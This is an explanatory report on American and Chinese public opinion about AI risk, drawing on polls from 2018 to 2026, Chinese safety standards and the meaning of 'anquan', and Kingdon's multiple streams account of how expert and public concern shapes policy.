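# AI safety as a public concern in the United States and China, and how expert agreement reaches companies and governments

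## How public concern and expert advice can reach companies and governments

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. This harm may come from misuse, malfunction, or loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. For years, the best-known warnings about loss of control came from scientists in Western countries. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, dates the first public signs of the same worry among China's elite scientists to around 2020. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the subject into wider public discussion, and in 2023 Britain and the United States each founded a government institute to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

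Ordinary people also worry about AI, and pollsters have surveyed them about it many times. It is harder to tell whether expert or public concern changes what companies build or what governments require. A minister who credits a scientist's advice for a new safety rule may have acted on that advice, or may have acted because of the next election or a similar move by a rival country. The United States and China are useful to compare because they are the main competitors in advanced AI and have very different political systems, so warnings may have to reach their governments by different routes.

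### Concern, salience, support and action

Discussions of public opinion on AI tend to conflate four things. *Concern* is the worry people report when a pollster asks about an issue. *Salience* is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. *Support for a policy* is approval of a particular measure, such as compulsory testing. *Action* is what a company or government does. A country can have a lot of any one of these and very little of the others.

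Polls from the weeks before the US congressional elections of November 2026 show a wide gap between support for AI safety standards and the importance of AI to people's votes. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 86% of adults in a September Quinnipiac University poll backed independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development. It also reports an AP-NORC poll two weeks later in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy. A member of Congress might expect a reward for passing a safety law based on the Quinnipiac result alone, but the AP-NORC result suggests that the law would decide few seats.

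Even that 35% overstates AI's priority for voters, because respondents could name as many issues as they liked. When people have to rank issues, they put others ahead of AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that the economy was the top issue for about four in ten voters and the state of democracy for about three in ten. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), from the polling firm Gallup, found the economy, healthcare and the Iran war in the lead. What officials believe voters care about may matter more than what voters actually care about. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% placed AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters.

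Opposition to data centres reflects real political feeling about AI, but it is weak evidence of worry about AI safety, because someone who objects to a data centre down the road may be thinking of electricity bills. The same Quinnipiac poll found 72% against building a data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of November's voters were also opposed.

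People may also hold an opinion about AI without acting on it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed 189 public opinion surveys on AI and found that 88% of the questions were about beliefs and judgements, while only 7% were about behaviour and 4% about emotions. They caution that a person's stated support or opposition does not show how likely it is to affect their political behaviour. Of the surveys whose sampling they analysed, just 18% used probability samples, which are drawn at random from the population. Another 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

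A survey of British adults illustrates how a headline can mislead. In it, 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the reverse. Pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but a headline reporting only that would leave out the largest group, the 43% who said the risks and benefits were equal.

*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) distinguishes three parts of government action, which are putting an issue on the agenda, adopting a policy, and carrying it out. A legislature can hold hearings for years without passing a law, and a regulator can publish a rule that it never enforces.

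### What "AI safety" means in English, and *anquan* in Chinese

In American debate, "AI safety" often refers to catastrophic risk from future systems. Sheehan notes that some people in AI policy regard this focus on speculative catastrophe as a distraction from harms that AI already causes, such as biased sentencing algorithms or the AI-driven targeting of weapons. Americans who tell a pollster that they want AI safety standards may therefore want quite different standards from one another.

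The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can be hard to interpret because it means both "safety" and "security". In a text about AI, it can refer to extreme risks, a model's cybersecurity, or keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's answers. The official idea of security has also been expanding. *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* traces this to the "holistic national security concept" that Xi Jinping introduced in 2014, whose list of security domains has come to include technology, data, food, energy and biology.

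China's detailed rules show that "safety testing" can cover things an English reader would not expect. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, released standards for generative AI. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, developers must guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", which include threats to national unity and social stability, are at the top of the list. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. CSET's translators at Georgetown University likewise judged that the *National Standard of the People's Republic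 of China*, a draft standard in the same field, dealt mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

Yet *anquan* does sometimes mean roughly what "safety" means in English. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of party leaders that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan pointed out that the clause was in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and that AI-generated content was in a separate section. He told the China Media Project that the party had previously used AI *anquan* mostly to mean ideological and content security. Colville thinks Western researchers have made too much of this convergence.

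Sheehan's reading rests on where one clause appears in a top-level document, while Colville's rests on the tests that companies must pass before they can launch a model. Both can be right, so it makes sense to read the word in context each time. Its meaning is easier to judge when a text names a specific danger. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns on AI risk and chose its quotations to show Chinese willingness to cooperate, but the phrase clearly does not refer to censorship.

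### Eight channels

A channel is a route by which the views of experts or the public can change a company's or government's decisions. Eight channels matter for AI safety.

| Channel | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct advice to leaders | Scientists brief the people who decide, and change their priorities | Access to leaders |
| Expert drafting of standards | Specialists write technical rules that regulators or companies then adopt | A standards body that officials heed |
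| Media coverage | Journalists make a danger widely known, and leaders respond to the attention | A free press |
| Elections and lobbying | Candidates court voters, and organised groups press officials | Competitive elections, for the voters' part |
| Staff inside companies | Employees who share the worry write company policy, object, or resign in public | Skills the company cannot easily replace |
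| Courts and liability | The prospect of losing a lawsuit makes precautions worth their cost | Independent courts |
| Incidents | A visible failure turns an abstract danger into a concrete one | Disclosure, which a free press makes likelier |
| Diplomacy | Governments make commitments to each other and then have to honour them | Other governments willing to deal |

China has no competitive national elections, its courts answer to the Communist Party, and censors control the news. Voters, judges and reporters therefore cannot force the leadership to act, as they sometimes can in the United States, but the party may choose to publicise a danger or respond to public anger.

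The other routes can be stronger in China. Sheehan observes that academics fill China's government advisory bodies and that officials consult them on policy, whereas technology executives often dominate the American debate. Wen Gao, a computer scientist who has written about catastrophic risk from AI, once led a study session on the technology for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Few American researchers address leaders at that level. Outsiders can seldom find out what the Politburo makes of such sessions.

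Standards are the other strong route. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe how laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to its latest guidance on AI risk. The guidance is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would with comparable guidance from its own standards institute. Because companies contribute as well as scientists, the standards can reflect industry's wishes along with expert advice.

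Lobbying gives American companies a strong channel to government. Signé summarises work by Khanal and colleagues, who describe the largest technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote some problems over others, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for both lobbying and research. He also reports a finding by the political scientist Daniel Schiff that members of Congress paid more attention to AI after people on social media did, but only when the public discussion was about AI's economic side and not its ethics. Schiff's finding leaves open whether concern about safety works more like discussion of ethics or of economics. If it works more like discussion of ethics, a rise in public concern may do little by itself.

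The United States and China differ largely in when the law comes into play. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of the two countries, describes the United States as preferring voluntary commitments, with lawsuits to deal with harm afterwards, and China as tending to adapt its legal rules in advance. A company in China must file its model with the CAC before it can legally launch it, so the need for the regulator's approval partly serves the purpose that fear of a lawsuit serves in America.

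Sheehan noted in 2024 that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety research, unlike leading American companies, and that much of the Chinese work came from universities. This suggests that Chinese companies have fewer employees with both the expertise and the standing to object than American companies do.

### Kingdon's multiple streams

Governments can ignore a warning for years and then pass a law in response within a few months. The best-known explanation is the "multiple streams" framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon set out in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

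Kingdon described three parallel streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should address. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, changes of leadership, interest groups and the public mood. Policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a political opening coincide, during what he called a "policy window". Someone usually has to bring the three together, and Kingdon called these people "policy entrepreneurs". They may be highly visible lobbyists or academics little known outside their field.

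A policy proposal may have to exist before officials turn to the problem it addresses, because attention often lurches to something else before anyone can design a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Most windows of opportunity close unused. A joint statement of alarm from AI researchers adds to the problem stream, but it adds nothing to the policy stream unless somebody has also written a workable rule.

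Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that dramatic events do not automatically open policy windows. Much depends on whether the public already cares, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment. Later scholars also split Kingdon's window in two. The first produces a commitment to act. The second, in which politicians bargain and opponents can use their vetoes, determines whether anything becomes law. A promise to regulate AI may therefore never become law.

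Kingdon built his account on American politics, and it is unclear how well it applies to China. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım ask which institutions researchers should examine when they apply it elsewhere. Signé summarises a review of 98 applications in the Global South, which found that policy entrepreneurs turn to other strategies, such as cultivating elite networks, where government is hierarchical and civic space is limited. Chinese professors on advisory committees seem to do something similar. On this reading, the politics stream in China would consist mostly of the leadership's own priorities.

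A more serious weakness is that the framework is so loose that a researcher looking back can describe almost any new law as three streams meeting. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their evidence. Cairney and Zahariadis tried to tighten it with conditions that a researcher can check, such as a sudden change in an indicator, a proposal with an acceptable cost, or weak organised opposition. But even a case that meets every condition shows only that circumstances favoured a new law, not whether it would have passed without the experts.

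### A three-part test of influence

To judge whether expert advice led a company or government to act, it helps to ask whether the action came after the advice, whether it matched what the advisers had asked for, and whether something else explains it better.

Timing is the easiest of these to check but proves the least, because some researchers have been warning about AI for so long that nearly any action comes after some warning. It can still rule out a claim of influence, as when a government made its decision before the experts reported.

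A match in content is stronger evidence of influence, especially when the detail is distinctive. In 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry wrote that AI should always be under human control. Sheehan points out that Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 used almost the same words. The match suggests influence, but the phrase is general enough that another drafter could have written it independently. An unusual threshold or reporting duty in both texts would be stronger evidence.

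The last question is the hardest because answering it requires knowing what would have happened without the advice. For example, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier AI risks from a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Weeks earlier Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, had joined Western colleagues in a paper on extreme risks from AI. Yao's advice may have influenced the decision, since the timing fits and the paper's content broadly matches the declaration's, but the signature is not proof that it did. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had repeatedly said they feared exclusion from international AI governance. Even a government with no worry about loss of control could have signed just to avoid being excluded.

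The test is deliberately strict and will miss some real influence. Advice may prevent a bad decision, leaving no decision to compare with the advice, or it may slowly change what officials assume. Private briefings leave little trace, which is a particular problem in China. Causes can also work together. For example, public support may make it safe for a politician to adopt an expert's proposal, and then it makes little sense to single out either one as the real cause. If a case fails the test, influence has not been demonstrated, but it may still have occurred.

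## What Americans think about AI risk, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it. By 2026 opinion had turned clearly negative, and most people told pollsters they were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But pollsters have worded the question in many different ways, which explains much of the difference between headline figures.

### Mild support in 2018

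*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports an early and unusually broad survey. The polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Respondents read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, drawn at random from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis, then said how much they supported or opposed developing AI. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 41% to 22%, and most of the rest were neutral. Reading about disease diagnosis just beforehand may have made some people more supportive, but other polls of the time were even more positive. In a 2018 Northeastern University and Gallup poll cited by Zhang and Dafoe, 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people live and work over the next ten years.

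Americans were already warier of very powerful AI. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Only 31% supported developing it, and 27% opposed it. About a third expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. About a quarter expected it to be good. The median respondent put the chance of its arrival by 2028 at 54%, and 82% of respondents agreed that AI, robots or both needed careful management.

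### The jump of 2023

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked members of its randomly recruited panel how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life. People can answer that their concern outweighs their excitement, that their excitement outweighs their concern, or that they feel both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series. In the latest round, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026.

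| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 19 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 23 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 40 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 40 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 43 |

In 2021, about two Americans were concerned about AI for every one who was excited. By 2026, the ratio was nearly six to one. Almost all of this shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The arrival of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, although Pew's question did not cover people's reasons. Different wording may account for a little of the change. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that in 2021 Pew opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs".

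The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but concern has shifted toward younger adults. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Young people use AI more than older people do and have become more worried about it, so familiarity is evidently not enough to reassure them.

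### Why Pew's gap is twice as wide as Quinnipiac's

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll, which calls randomly generated telephone numbers, asked 1,397 adults a different question, whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. This 21-point gap is about half the 43-point gap Pew found three months later.

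Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the middle answer. Pew offered one, which 37% of people chose, while Quinnipiac offered none and only 11% didn't pick a side. If the same people had answered both questions, the negative share would be only 3 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in Pew's (55% vs. 52%), but the positive share would be 25 points higher (34% vs. 9%). On that assumption, people in the middle mostly lean towards "more good than harm" when they have to choose.

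The two polls surveyed different people, and Pew asks about a feeling while Quinnipiac asks for a prediction. Someone can be uneasy about AI in general and still expect it to save them an hour a day. Mixed feelings were common among Quinnipiac's own respondents. In the same March survey, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both.

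Both results can therefore be right. Pew's poll better shows how few people are enthusiastic about AI, while Quinnipiac's better shows how people would split if they had to vote yes or no.

The subject of a poll question can matter as much as the choice of answers. Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education by 64% to 27%, but they divided almost evenly on health care, 45% to 43%. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults. In that survey, 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. With the same answer choices, 31% expected its effect on themselves to be negative and 23% positive, which narrowed the gap from 24 points to 8.

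Roser compared five recent surveys, all using probability samples, and found more negative than positive views in every one. The surveys were by Pew, Quinnipiac, Gallup, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,320 adults that summer. In the Ipsos survey, of 2,545 adults in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Roser excluded opt-in polls. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew put the same question to its random panel. It is well established that Americans' views of AI are more negative than positive, though the size of the gap depends on the question.

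### The polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the public had heard about several AI security incidents and about warnings from company leaders. Quinnipiac polled again from 24 to 27 September, asking 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. Newspapers reported the combined figure of 73%.

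The same respondents wanted AI companies to show restraint but did not expect them to do so voluntarily. Most (86%) backed independent safety standards, and only 9% opposed them. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including the 45% who chose "none at all".

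Other pollsters got compatible answers. From 24 to 28 September, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development without stopping it.

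The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose before the events of the summer. In Quinnipiac's polls, it went from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Many of the new pessimists may have been people who had not made up their minds before. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, the results were almost the same as in March, with 53% expecting more harm and 34% more good. Some narrower worries did grow in 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October in which more people than before thought AI was moving too fast.

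The 73% figure is also easy to over-read because the question contains both "could" and "potentially". A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred might sensibly answer "somewhat concerned". Far fewer Americans agree when asked whether extinction is *likely*. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

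A September poll for Politico asked how large the risk was and got a figure much closer to Quinnipiac's. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) apparently describe the same poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A politician could truthfully claim that a quarter, two-thirds or three-quarters of the public fears extinction. None of these figures can be compared with the 12% from 2018 to show a trend, because the 2018 question was about the results of one hypothetical technology.

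### Jobs, misuse, children and data centres

For many people, survival is not the main worry about AI. Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. This is consistent with the 73%, since a person can fear for human survival because of what other people might do with AI. But the public is less concerned about loss of control, the danger at the centre of many scientists' warnings, than about human misuse.

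Worry about job losses is more common and more concrete. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac's comparable figure rose faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Yet only 30% of employed people in the March survey were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. People expect the harm to fall mostly on others, which may help explain why widespread worry produces little political pressure.

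One person can also hold several of these worries at once, and a survey that allows only one answer would record only part of them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main concern was jobs, including his own, and he described a line of self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night. He then brought up the film *Terminator*.

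Poll questions about children mostly concern schooling, which is a narrower topic than child safety. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64% said AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. Pew's October survey also found a sharp rise, driven by young adults, in the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on schools. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who uses AI to write assignments but is deeply concerned about what it does to children.

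Privacy was already a prominent concern in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe's respondents put surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy at the top of a list of 13 problems for governments and companies to manage. In February 2026, 71% of Pew's respondents said AI would make their personal information less secure.

Opposition to a local data centre grew by seven points between March and September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In March Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. These answers don't show that the backlash is unrelated to AI's dangers, because the interviewers read out only those three reasons and gave opponents no way to say they feared the technology.

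### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be the more worried party. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were nearly equal, at 50% and 51%. In June 2026 Democrats were the more concerned party, by 56% to 49%. Since the national total was the same in 2026 as in 2023, Democrats must have become more worried and Republicans less.

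The gap between Democrats and Republicans is wider when pollsters measure how strongly people worry about AI than when they measure whether people worry at all. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats and only 28% of Republicans were *very* concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, shows a similar pattern, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. Asked about the pace of AI, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC it was "too fast".

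The most likely cause is the change of president. The Washington Times (2026) reports an Axios and Harris poll in which Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024. Two years later, after the Trump administration had embraced the industry and cut back federal oversight, hardly any Democrats viewed the companies favourably. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a reversal in confidence in the government, with Democrats now having less faith than Republicans in its ability to regulate AI. Democrats' answers about AI may therefore partly reflect their opinion of Donald Trump and his allies in the industry, and could soften under a Democratic president.

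The parties remain closer on policy than one would expect from these figures. In March, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Large majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

### Why so much worry moves so few votes

AI ranked low among voters' priorities in 2026, even though it worried many of them. In The Argument's survey, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

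Expecting AI to end humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether voters treat it as a leading political issue. While 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, only about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly one in 14 (7%) of those who expect extinction, though rounding makes the figure imprecise, compared with 6% of all voters. Either people do not mean "likely" very literally when they answer such questions, or they see no connection between the danger and their vote.

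The second explanation has some support. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but voters who wanted more caution had no obvious party to support. Claims Journal reported that many candidates in both parties were running against AI expansion. It linked AI's prominence in the campaign to data centres and jobs, so votes for those candidates would be weak evidence of concern about AI safety.

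Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. The comparison is plausible, though abortion was already a much more familiar issue than AI has been so far, with better-organised campaigns on both sides and a clearer party to blame.

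### Does fear of China override caution?

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. If the public agreed, the large majorities for safety standards would matter less than they seem to. Several polls appear to show that the public does agree and others that it does not, largely because pollsters asked different questions.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) interpreted its results as "a resounding yes" to the idea that America must win the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found much less enthusiasm. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a survey by the polling firm Change Research that, unlike the other two, asked people to weigh the race against safety.

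| Source | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave 6 or more, 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Importance of the US being the world's leader in AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
| Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Importance of several government aims for AI | About 80% rated human control highly, and slightly under half competing with China |
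| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, or keeping the lead over China | A majority chose stricter rules |

RAND's and Pew's results are closer than their headline figures. RAND's 72% includes people who gave leadership only 6 out of 10, and Pew's total rises to 77% if "somewhat important" answers are included. Together, the surveys show that most Americans would like their country to lead, and that roughly four in ten feel strongly about it. Similarly, 69% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll thought it important to stay ahead of China. People can want the country to lead and also want strict safety rules.

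To test whether people want AI regulation more than they want America to lead in AI, a poll has to make them choose. Change Research did this, and most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead as a result. Even with that trade-off stated, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when a majority also supported slowing China's AI development, so these voters cared about the race but put it second to regulation. AP-NORC didn't make people choose, but it had them rate each aim on the same scale, and far more rated human control highly than American leadership.

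Zhang and Dafoe had tried a more direct test in 2018, by giving people different messages before asking about policy. A nationalist message and a message about AI's threat to humanity had no effect on people's views. Information about the dangers of an arms race with China slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI.

The evidence therefore suggests that fear of China does not cancel out the public's caution, at least while losing the lead remains hypothetical, though it may do so for particular groups. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important. The share was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. A Republican president who invokes China is speaking to the voters most likely to be persuaded, including older Americans.

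## What people in China think about AI risk, and how it compares with other countries

McClain and Park reported that in June 2026 only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. People in China are far more positive in the international surveys that cover both countries. This difference appears across several questions, so the wording of any one question cannot explain it. It is harder to interpret because many Chinese people who welcome AI are also anxious about their work, and some may hesitate to give a pollster an unwelcome answer.

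### The gap between China and the United States

The most detailed comparison comes from the polling company Ipsos, which has asked about AI in many countries every year since 2022. Stanford HAI's yearly data compilation, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), uses the Ipsos survey of March and April 2025, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Excitement about products and services that use AI was highest in China and Indonesia, and fewer than half of respondents in each country said these products made them nervous. *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026), an essay on the history behind Chinese attitudes, cites the same data on people's views of AI's benefits, along with a workplace survey by the accounting firm KPMG and Australian academics. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* adds the views of Generation Z, people now roughly in their teens and twenties.

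| Survey | Sample | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, as Qian cites it | 23,216 adults, 30 countries, 2025 | AI does more good than harm | Over 85% | Under 45% |
| KPMG, as Qian cites it | 48,340 people, 47 countries | Willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work | 73% | 52% |
| GlobeScan | Generation Z, from 31,960 people in 33 markets, 2025 | The dangers of AI are a "very serious" problem | 13% | 40% |

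The Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm, shows an even wider gap. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, reports that the survey found 87% of people in China trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. "Trust in AI" is vague, and respondents may be thinking of the technology, the companies or their country's prospects. KPMG asked a narrower question, whether people would rely on AI's output and give it the information it needs, and found a gap less than half as large.

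Estimates for China also vary. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey in which 69% of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. That is well below the Ipsos figure but well above the American one.

GlobeScan's samples of young people must be fairly small, since the survey averaged fewer than 1,000 respondents of all ages in each market. Even with only 200 young people in each country, the 27-point difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

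### Where other countries stand

Two surveys published in September 2026, each covering 37 countries, seem to disagree about how people feel about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people in Pew's survey were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and inequality. Five days later, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern in Gallup's survey. Both findings can be right, since people elsewhere may have the same mixed feelings about AI as Americans do.

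Pew found worry about AI especially widespread in high-income countries, and Gallup found high levels of it in the West. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, which did not include China, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) only Italy matched them. South Korea is also a rich country but had the lowest share, at 16%, so wealth alone cannot explain the worry.

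A country's rank can change greatly with the question. Italy tied for first in Pew's survey for the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI, but only 13% of young Italians told GlobeScan that AI's dangers were very serious, the same share as in China. Only 19% of Indian adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited, yet 40% of young Indians told GlobeScan the dangers were very serious, which tied India with the United States for the highest share. Age may account for part of this, since Pew's figures cover all adults. But GlobeScan asked only about the dangers, while Pew compared concern with excitement, and people who are very excited about AI can take its dangers seriously without being more concerned than excited.

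China's position in polls is more consistent than India's or Italy's. It ranks near the top for excitement about AI and belief in its benefits, and near the bottom for seeing it as dangerous, at least among young people.

Surveys of what foreigners think of Chinese AI don't measure Chinese opinion, though headlines make the two easy to confuse. Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, describes a poll by the consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. More respondents distrusted Chinese models than trusted them.

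### What students at two elite universities thought in 2024

International surveys rarely ask Chinese respondents about extinction or a pause in AI development. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked about these topics in April 2024, surveying 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two leading universities. They recruited participants through online forums open only to current students and paid each one 3 to 20 yuan.

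| Statement | Agree (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12 | 7 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35 | 21 | 43 |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26 | 14 | 61 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 | 19 | 64 |
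| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 18 | 33 |

Half the students expected AI to surpass human intelligence, but only about one in six thought it could threaten humanity. They ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

Corvino and Li point out that American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023, so the ranking does not seem to be distinctively Chinese. The American polls are about a year older than the student survey, though, and American opinion may have changed since.

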